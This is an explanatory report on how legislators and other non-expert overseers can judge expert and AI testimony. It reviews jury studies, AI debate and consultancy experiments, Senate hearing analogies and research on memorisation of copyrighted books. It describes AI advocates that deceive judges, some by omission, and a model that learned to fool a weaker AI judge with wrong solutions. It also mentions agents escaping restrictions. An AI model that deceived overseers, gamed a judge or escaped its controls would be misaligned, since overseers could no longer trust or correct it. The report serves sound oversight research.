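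Hearing from two opposed experts did not help the less skilled people, who needed help most. This fits the theory that competition between speakers reveals the truth when they can prove their claims, since these experts couldn't prove theirs. Letting the experts argue helped both the less and the more skilled people overall, but not on hard problems. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. Overseers mostly need help with hard questions, so this result is discouraging for hearings, and perhaps for schemes in which AI models argue in front of a non-expert.

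Fines worked much better, even at $1. The $1 fine's success surprised Boudreau and McCubbins because an expert could earn $5.50 by fooling all eleven listeners typically present. With occasional checks and no fine, people lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems, when they would have lost nothing by leaving every problem blank. They may have trusted the experts more because they knew about the checks, while the dishonest expert had no reason to stop lying. The estimates are rough, though. Adding a $1 fine to the occasional checks raised earnings on hard problems to 43 cents, but a $2 fine raised them to only 14 cents.

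The experts could recommend only one of two answers, so they could not tell a half-truth. A fine for false statements would not deter a developer who misleads a regulator by leaving something out. The less skilled group also included people who had scored higher than 87% of test-takers, so the gap between them and the experts was narrower than the gap between most senators and an AI engineer.

### Real juries do better than mock ones

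Studies of real trials are more reassuring. Researchers have asked judges to write down how they would have decided cases that a jury was hearing. In the classic study that Hans cites, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil trials. They disagreed about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If jurors had trouble following the science, we would expect them to disagree with judges more often when the science was harder.

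Agreement between judges and juries is weaker evidence than it looks, because they would still agree 62.5% of the time if each convicted three quarters of defendants at random. Judges also miss many of the flaws that jurors miss, and a persuasive but mistaken expert could mislead both. Hans acknowledges that judges can be wrong and notes that only about 7% of federal judges studied science or technology at college.

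Better evidence comes from Arizona, where jurors may ask witnesses questions. Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil trials there and recorded the juries' deliberations. Of the 257 questions jurors asked experts, only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. During deliberations, jurors tried to work out whether the experts were right, and those who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence. Mock jurors usually read a transcript alone, so they can't question the experts or discuss the testimony with other jurors.

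Richard Lempert looked at 13 unusually complex trials that scholars or journalists had examined closely, and judged 11 of the verdicts to be highly or moderately defensible. In one trade secrets case, the jurors seem to have been baffled by the chemistry, but nearly all favoured a sensible verdict because they didn't need a chemist's understanding to decide fairly. This is encouraging for lay overseers, who also need only enough knowledge to make the right decision.

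When juries went wrong, Lempert mostly blamed other people. In one asbestos case, several plaintiffs had the lung disease asbestosis, some more severely than others. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the jury awarded damages as if all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The disease varies from person to person, but the defence called no witness to explain this. The jurors seem to have reasoned sensibly from an incomplete account.

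Real and mock juries may differ less than these results suggest, because researchers rarely know the right verdict in a real trial, and a defensible verdict can still rest on bad science. In the experiments, people often miss a flaw in a study when nobody points it out. Jurors in real trials usually reach reasonable decisions after lawyers, witnesses and fellow jurors have had days or weeks to point out problems.

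### What a hearing lacks

Legislators get less of that help, because each side in a trial can call an expert, but at a hearing the committee chooses the witnesses. A developer may testify without any critic who knows its systems, or may decline to appear, as Sam Altman did in September 2026. Legislators could then easily repeat the asbestos jury's mistake. A critic who does testify has usually seen only what the developer chose to release, and may have to raise general doubts. Such doubts are more likely to make members sceptical of testimony in general than sensitive to its quality.

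Before a trial, each side can also force the other to hand over documents, so a lawyer can confront an expert with the expert's own test results. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but they don't do so for every hearing, and a member acting alone can only request records, as Casar did with OpenAI's logs. Without the records, a member who suspects that an answer is incomplete will struggle to identify what is missing.

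Members of a House committee also usually get only five minutes each to question a witness, including the witness's answers, and the next member often changes the subject. A lawyer can spend hours on one expert, returning to a question until the answer is clear. The questions that helped mock jurors spot weak research were about specific flaws in a particular study. Even with good staff, few members could explain such a flaw, ask about it and follow up in five minutes.

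Nobody screens the witnesses' science beforehand, as a judge is supposed to in court, and committee members don't have to discuss what they heard until they agree. They may also have taken a public position already. Legislators with strong views about AI often ask to join the committee, whereas courts try to keep people with strong views about a case off the jury. Hans describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Each group was more convinced by the study that supported its view, and the groups' views moved further apart.

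## What have debate and consultancy experiments found with non-expert judges?

AI researchers also face the lay overseer's problem. They train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can't rate an answer reliably when the model knows more about the subject than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue against each other while a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Debate works only if lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers have since tested it on hundreds of people, using questions with known answers so they could count how often non-experts believed the expert who was right.

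### A story the judge can't read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a set-up that several later experiments adapted. Each judge got a hard comprehension question about a science fiction story of about 5,000 words, with two possible answers, one of them right. Only the advocates could read the story. General knowledge was almost no help with fiction, so judges nearly always started out thinking the two answers were about equally likely.

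A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and wrote down how likely each answer seemed.
2. Two advocates, whom the researchers had assigned at random to opposite answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge commented or asked questions and gave new probabilities, and the advocates replied in turn.
4. After each round, the judge either ended the debate or paid a small penalty to continue.

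Each speech could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. Software highlighted exact quotations, so judges knew those words were in the story, but anything else an advocate wrote might be false. The quotations were therefore the judge's only direct evidence, and the average debate revealed just 3.5% of the story.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single advocate, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The judge doesn't know whether the consultant's answer is right. Michael and colleagues gave consultants twice as much space per turn, so that judges could see as much text per round as in a debate.

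They scored judges on the probability *p* that they finally gave to the right answer, minus a charge for each of the *t* times they chose to continue:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who reports 50% confidence and stops at once scores −1. A judge who reports 90% and stops scores −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes false confidence.

### One advocate or two

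The advocates and judges were 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team. In some sessions GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, replaced the human advocates.

| Advocates | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Two AI models (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
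| One AI model (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points when the advocates were human. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two were equally good. There was no clear difference when the advocates were AIs.

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of all human consultancies, they must have been right in roughly 88% of those where the consultant was honest. Judges' average score in human consultancies was −1.24, compared with −0.89 in human debates. They would have scored higher in the consultancies by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopping there.

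GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because catching a clumsy lie is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Today's models argue much better, so this result is weak evidence about them.

The human consultants often deceived judges by leaving things out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants also quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together, so extensive, accurate quotation was not a sign of honesty. A long reply full of genuine extracts from a developer's records could mislead a legislator in the same way.

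In debates, an opponent could supply the missing passage but didn't always do so. Of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest advocate had failed to present important evidence from the story in 46%. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had persuaded them.

### More persuasive advocates

A developer's representatives are usually good at persuading people, so it matters whether persuasive skill makes judges more or less likely to reach the right answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with the same kind of story and AI advocates. In one of their methods, a model wrote up to 16 versions of each argument and another model picked the most persuasive, much as a press office might test several drafts of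 a letter and send the most reassuring one.

With highly persuasive advocates, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and answers. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Extra skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, and consultants more when they argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models, trained on human feedback, already argued well for right answers and so had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

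In some debates, human judges could ask questions after each round, but this didn't make them more accurate. The result surprised Khan and colleagues, because judges can use questions to direct a debate towards whatever they are unsure about. It suggests that a committee may gain more from inviting an informed opponent than from giving its members more time for questions.

Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on checked quotations, because without them an advocate with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Even genuine quotations don't settle every question. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in one story is travelling together. One advocate says the family wants to colonise planets, and quotes a relative's plans for a community full of babies. The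 other says the family wants money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about his fortune. Both quotations are real, but at least one is misleading about the family's motive.

### Does the arguing help, or just hearing both sides?

Arnesen and colleagues separated these two explanations by adding versions of consultancy with a second consultant. In one, an AI judge assessed the consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. In another, the judge read both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant had seen the other's.

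| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, assessed separately | 72% |
| Two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points of accuracy that judges gained from hearing a debate instead of one consultant therefore came from comparing a case for each side. Letting the advocates see and answer each other's arguments added at most two points. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates, in which the advocates could not reply to each other, as after longer ones.

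Other experiments with AI judges also found no clear benefit from extra rounds of debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found no significant difference between one round and three. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change. A committee that can't arrange a live debate could therefore get much of the benefit from two written statements, one from the developer and one from an equally informed critic. The evidence is weaker for human judges, since those in Michael and colleagues' experiment sometimes made mistakes by stopping after one round.

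Facing an opponent can also change the evidence an advocate presents. Arnesen and colleagues trained one model to win debates and another to win consultancies. The trained debater quoted nearly twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training the consultant made no clear difference.

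### When a second expert doesn't help

In the earliest experiments on these stories, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and her colleagues ran one-round and two-round debates with human advocates and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues thought their debates worked because they were longer, more flexible and more interactive, but that explanation looks doubtful now that others have found little benefit from extra rounds or from judges' questions.

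How much debate helps may depend on what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. It clearly did when the advocates had an article that the judge couldn't see, unless the judge was very weak. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped a little or not at all, and it made some judges worse. Judges who could read the article themselves did better than judges who relied on advocates.

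Debate therefore seems to make up for a lack of access to information better than for a lack of expertise. An overseer who can get the records and has someone able to read them should have them read first, and treat debate as a substitute for when that isn't possible.

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critic helps even when nothing is hidden. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, it was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and after it responded, the judge did much less checking and mostly summarised the disagreement. Five combinations are too few to show which of the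 two conditions mattered more.

Where the critic helped, it improved judges' sensitivity. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. In mock trials, opposing experts mostly made jurors more sceptical in general, perhaps because jurors could not test what either expert said, whereas these judges could work through the problem themselves.

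A critic can also win unfairly by writing more. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker AI judge would accept. The model learned to fool the judge with wrong solutions when there was no critic, and adding one kept the judge reliable for much longer. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left out some useful detail. People may react differently to length, but a regulator could reasonably give a developer and its critics the same page limit.

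### Advisers who choose their own side

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, far more often than would be acceptable in a real adviser. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments also included "open consultancy", where the consultant argues for the answer it thinks is right. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with images.

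In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, judges found the consultant about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. When the researchers added an opponent who argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the mistakes but also rejected a few more right answers. Open consultancy models a sincere developer better than ordinary consultancy, where the consultant is assigned an answer, because an engineer who believes a mistaken account will probably defend it as convincingly as a true one.

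In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied human judges in the same position. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could talk to an AI model and knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

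Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. Accepting all of the model's initial answers would have scored 75%. Participants who questioned the model caught some of its mistakes but rejected a larger number of its right answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference too small to be conclusive. They did clearly better on the questions that the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison. It might therefore be worth asking a developer for the best case against its own conclusion, since an overseer gains most from spotting the occasional bad explanation.

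In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a competent deceiver, or on a model with consistent but mistaken beliefs. This method is also unlikely to work on a witness whose lawyers have checked the testimony for consistency.

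Their other experiment gave people much more time, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw an AI model's answer before starting, and half also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

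Congressional staff who start with a developer's explanation and then search for background could easily do the same. It might help to write down beforehand what they would expect to find if the explanation were false, though Recchia and colleagues didn't test that.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Overseers often have strong views about AI, but judges are unlikely to have strong feelings about an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones, before and after hearing from one or two AI advisers that cited sources. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

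| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Consultancy made the mainstream group worse and the sceptics somewhat better. For the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

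In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer at the end. When the judge was wrong and the consultant right, 75% changed their minds. Judges were therefore more likely to change their minds when the consultant was right, but a single misinformed consultant still persuaded about half of them to give up a right answer. Most judges gave way in both cases, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggers resistance.

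*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study with 507 people and a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered little-known topics in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy barely changed with consultancy, going from 51% to 49%.

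A judge who is right 58% of the time is still only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The advocates had no hidden text to quote from, and each speech was limited to 100 words. Judges' confidence was also a poorer guide to their accuracy than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 94% of the time in that experiment, but 74% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study. The two studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Khan's judges could base their confidence on checked quotations.

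Carro and colleagues also tested groups, which are closer to a committee. When they combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting groups of two to four discuss the debate for up to ten minutes did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Mock jurors who discussed DNA evidence understood it better, so discussion may need more time, or evidence that the group can work through together, to help.

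An overseer could ask an AI model to judge instead, but Carro and colleagues found that the effect of debate then depends heavily on the model. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Debate assumes that an honest opponent can point to the flaw in a false argument. When Barnes and Christiano tested debates with human advocates and judges, they found that a dishonest advocate could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody had a practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* (2020) and had no solution to it.

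For example, suppose an advocate claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that it has no factors except 1 and itself. If it isn't prime, it has a factor between 2 and its square root. The advocate therefore divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. If the number is the product of two different primes, exactly one of the ten claims is false.

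The opponent can know that the number isn't prime without knowing its factors. If an odd number *n* is prime, then 2 to the power *n* − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For 15, 2¹⁴ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 can't be prime. This calculation doesn't find the factors, 3 and 5. A computer can run the test on a 600-digit number almost instantly, but finding the factors may take too long to be practical.

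The honest opponent therefore has to guess which of the ten ranges contains the factor. If the advocate then splits each chosen range into ten for two more rounds, the opponent has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly every time. The judge sees an opponent who objects to the conclusion but can't name a false step, and would see the same thing if the number were prime and the opponent were lying.

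A developer could produce such an argument without meaning to. Suppose it gives a regulator 200 reasons why an agent can't escape its restrictions. An outside expert who has watched similar agents escape is sure that one of the reasons is wrong, but can't tell which. The regulator will accept complicated bad arguments if it requires the expert to name the flaw, and reject complicated good ones if it doesn't.

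*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes changing the opponent's job. One advocate, the prover, still breaks the claim into steps. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the false one. In the example, the estimator could give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. The prover must then show that some of these estimates are wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the factor is either. Even if the ten steps were independent, the chance that all of them held would be only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the judge would have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

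This is a mathematical result about idealised advocates, not an experiment with people. It also assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. Long arguments can easily violate that assumption. If each of 200 independent steps has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is only a 13% chance that they all hold. A regulator could still use the basic idea by asking a critic how likely each of the developer's reasons is to fail, instead of requiring the critic to find the one that does.

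*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has advisers work together, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. This could suit two sincere experts, but a developer that benefits from confusion has little reason to take part.

### From the laboratory to a hearing

Researchers can score judges because they know the right answers. Michael and colleagues also told judges the answer after every session, so judges could learn from their mistakes. A legislator may wait years to find out whether an account was accurate, or never find out. Debate experiments also mostly measure how well judges answer factual questions, and some questions have no single right answer. How many agents joined an attack is a matter of fact, but whether a model is safe enough to release depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

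Assigning sides at random makes false accounts far more common than they probably are in real oversight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 accounts from developers are right, and an overseer judges them as well as people judged human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment. The overseer would accept about 792 of the right accounts and reject 60 of the 100 wrong ones, judging 85% of all accounts correctly. An overseer who believed every account would be correct 90% of the time but would catch none of the wrong ones. Which is better depends on whether the overseer would rather delay a safe product or approve a dangerous one. An overseer who knew that most accounts were right would probably be more trusting and catch fewer than 60 of the wrong ones.

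Checked quotations are harder to get outside the laboratory. In the experiments, software compared each quotation with the complete story, and an opponent could quote any passage the other advocate had left out. Developers usually hold the records and decide what to release. When OpenAI limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from its agents' reasoning, readers could see the agents' exact words but had to rely on METR's judgement that the excerpts were representative.

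An equally informed opponent is probably the hardest thing to supply. Without one, the overseer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the same point about anyone who has to decide whether to accept one AI model's answer. An outside critic may know far more about AI than a senator, but without the logs may be no better at judging what happened in a particular incident. Elasky and colleagues' critics didn't help when they had no advantage over the judge.

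Unlike these judges, overseers can take weeks, demand documents and talk to a company's staff. The experimenters also told consultants to argue for wrong answers, and the consultants lost little if a judge caught them, whereas a developer may face the same regulator again. The 40% deception rate therefore doesn't estimate how often developers mislead regulators. The advantage of two advocates over one is more likely to carry over to real oversight, since it appeared with student debaters, with persuasive AI models and with judges who held strong views on COVID-19. In each of those experiments, though, both advocates had the same material.

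## Which analogies have developers used before legislators, and how accurate were they?

Witnesses at Senate hearings usually have about five minutes to explain a technology, so they use a lot of analogies. People still repeat several from two hearings in 2023. Computer scientists and judges have since tested one of these unusually thoroughly, the claim that a model learns from reading as a person does and keeps no copies.

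To judge any of these comparisons fairly, an overseer has to consider what people knew at the time and which limits the witness stated.

### "A tool, not a creature"

On 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal read Sam Altman his earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and asked what his biggest nightmare was. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman replied about jobs and said people should think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature", and one they had "a great deal of control over". He added that such systems were good at "tasks, not jobs".

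Another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, challenged this misreading. He told the senators that he didn't think Altman's worst fear was employment, and that Altman hadn't said what it was. Altman then said he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". At first, he may simply have answered the part of a double question that interested the senator most, but without Marcus the committee might have moved on believing that a warning about human extinction was about unemployment.

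Most people would infer from "tool" that a system does nothing until someone uses it. In May 2023 that was a fair description of how most people used GPT-4, which was to type a question and read the answer. Marcus mentioned one exception, Auto-GPT, which outside programmers had built soon after GPT-4's release. It had direct access to the internet and could write code. Such agents are now ordinary products, and "tool" would poorly describe how OpenAI's agents behaved in the July 2026 incident. But Altman was describing GPT-4 and similar systems, and he qualified this description by saying that he expected GPT-4 to "entirely automate away some jobs" and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong."

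Those limits were repeated less reliably than the slogan. Altman had made the same comparison at a dinner with lawmakers, which CNN (2023) reported on the day of the hearing. Representative Ro Khanna summarized it as saying that AI is a tool, not a "creature", and helps with "tasks, not jobs". He praised Altman for "ramping down the hype". Khanna's summary was about AI in general rather than GPT-4, though it isn't clear whether he or Altman broadened the claim.

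IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, Christina Montgomery, used the same word to argue for a policy. "AI is just a tool," she told the senators, "and tools can serve different purposes." She concluded that Congress should regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. That approach would suit hammers, whose danger depends on how people use them, but it works less well when a model has a fault before anyone uses it. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. A tendency to invent things can cause trouble in any use, so it makes sense to also test for it before release.

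Marcus preferred to compare AI systems to "bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". A bull acts on its own, so the comparison supports his proposal that independent scientists examine models before companies release them widely. But it is flawed because a bull is obviously dangerous, while a chatbot's false answer looks just like a true one.

### Printing presses, Photoshop and nuclear inspectors

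Senator Hawley had asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Altman used both kinds of comparison. He hoped for "a printing press moment", and later named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent for global rules on AI. The nuclear comparison is more useful to a legislator because he said what the two cases had in common, whereas he didn't say which features of the printing press he had in mind. He said that powerful models need scarce chips, that few companies can supply those chips, and that the United States has power over those companies, and an overseer can check each of these claims.

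Hawley also asked whether models that predict public opinion could help someone manipulate voters. Altman replied that Photoshop had fooled people for a while, but that they "pretty quickly developed an understanding" that pictures might be altered. He said AI would be "like that, but on steroids", and that its interactivity would call for regulation and public education as well. The comparison suggests that people will adapt. That seems reasonable for fake pictures, but Hawley was asking about persuasion. Knowing that an image may be fake doesn't help people resist bad arguments like those that swayed people in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment.

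Some analogies come from legislators. Blumenthal proposed "nutrition labels" for AI models, and Altman called it a great idea. Marcus agreed but pointed out a technical difficulty. If a test question was in a model's training data, a right answer may show only that the model memorised it. The label's accuracy figure would then be too high, and outsiders couldn't tell without knowing what that data contained.

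### The student in the gallery

Two months later, another Senate subcommittee held a hearing on copyright. Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, testified that AI models study data "much like a person visiting an art gallery or library". He said they learn patterns that recur across billions of images and don't store the data (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024). In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Brooks (2023) wrote, "Training data is not stored in the model," and added that models do not "collage" or "stitch" together existing works.

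A visitor to a gallery leaves with ideas and perhaps some skill, but takes none of the paintings and owes the painters nothing for their influence. Brooks drew a similar conclusion about models. He argued that models learn only facts and structures that copyright doesn't protect, so training them is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission.

Much of this was accurate. Brooks's written testimony included a picture of a hand with nine fingers, which Stable Diffusion would hardly have produced if it had been searching a database of photographs. The sizes point the same way. According to figures that a London court later accepted, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion was about 220 terabytes and the model's weights were 3.44 gigabytes. Stability said it trained on two billion images, which leaves

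$$\frac{3.44 \text{ billion bytes}}{2 \text{ billion images}} \approx 1.7 \text{ bytes per image}$$

or roughly enough for two letters of text. The model can't contain copies of most of those pictures. It could still contain copies of a few, because an average doesn't show how the space is distributed. The overall fidelity of the bank's loan rule hid its misses in the same way.

Researchers had been extracting memorised text from language models since at least 2021, and Brooks's testimony did mention the problem for images. Two pages after the flat statement, he described "overfitting", a "training defect" that makes a model overrepresent parts of a particular image and might let a determined user produce "a lookalike work". His example was a model that has seen only sunsets and concludes that the sky is always orange. A hurried reader could miss the point, because the example illustrates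 wrong generalisation better than copying. Brooks called overfitting "defective behavior" in written answers the following month (*Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, 2023).

His opening statement said that models don't store training data but left out the exception. Senators had to read to page nine to learn that models sometimes produce something close to that data. He may have run short of time, or thought the exception too rare to matter.

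Another witness, Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who also thinks that training is usually fair use, said a language model was more like a student than "a scribe in a monastery." But he qualified the analogy, saying that models "typically" don't copy their data in any literal sense, and that whether they produce something new or an infringing "cut and paste" depends on how developers train them.

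Sag also mentioned that developers copy works when they assemble and prepare the training data, a step the gallery comparison omits. He said this was the copying that needed a fair-use justification. A closer match would be someone who photographed every picture in the gallery and took the photographs home to study. The gallery comparison is therefore incomplete for a senator deciding about training, even if the finished model has memorised nothing.

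### How much models memorise

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), a team of computer scientists and lawyers, measured memorisation book by book in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models, whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training.

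They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and did the same again, until they reached the end of the book. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

A model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Long passages of ordinary prose are far less predictable than that, so Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%.

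To check that models couldn't pass this test by guessing, the researchers tried it on books published after the models were trained. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one novel, the most predictable of about 62,000 other passages had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows how much of two other books was in passages that a model would reproduce in at least 1% of attempts, or in at least 50%. *Sandman Slim* is by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta with other authors.

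| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1 in 100 | *Harry Potter*, 1 in 2 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 100 | *Sandman Slim*, 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the downloadable model Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) also got commercial models from four companies to reproduce book text, ranging from part of a first chapter to nearly entire books.

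Meta had released Llama 1 five months before Brooks testified, so the exception already existed, but nobody had yet measured it in this way. Cooper's team tested no image generators and none of Stability's models, so their results don't show that he was wrong about Stable Diffusion. But his written statement also covered language models, and it was false as a general claim about them, though it would have been true to say that most models keep no copy of most works.

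Cooper and colleagues think both sides in the copyright lawsuits oversimplify. Authors' lawyers describe models as giant copying machines, which is wrong for most books. Developers describe them as collections of statistical correlations, which is true but doesn't rule out copies, because a model can learn one book's patterns closely enough to write the book out.

### Two rulings in one week

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich considered whether a model contains copies, and seemed to reach opposite answers.

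The London case was about Stable Diffusion itself. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its training claims because there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November the High Court held that it wasn't. The judge reasoned that an object that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy, and she described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

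That finding is close to what Brooks told the Senate, and it concerned his company's own product. But William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never argued that the model stored its pictures. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights had involved copying. The court accepted that image models can memorise, for instance when a watermark appears on many training images, but said it had no evidence of this for any of the works in the case.

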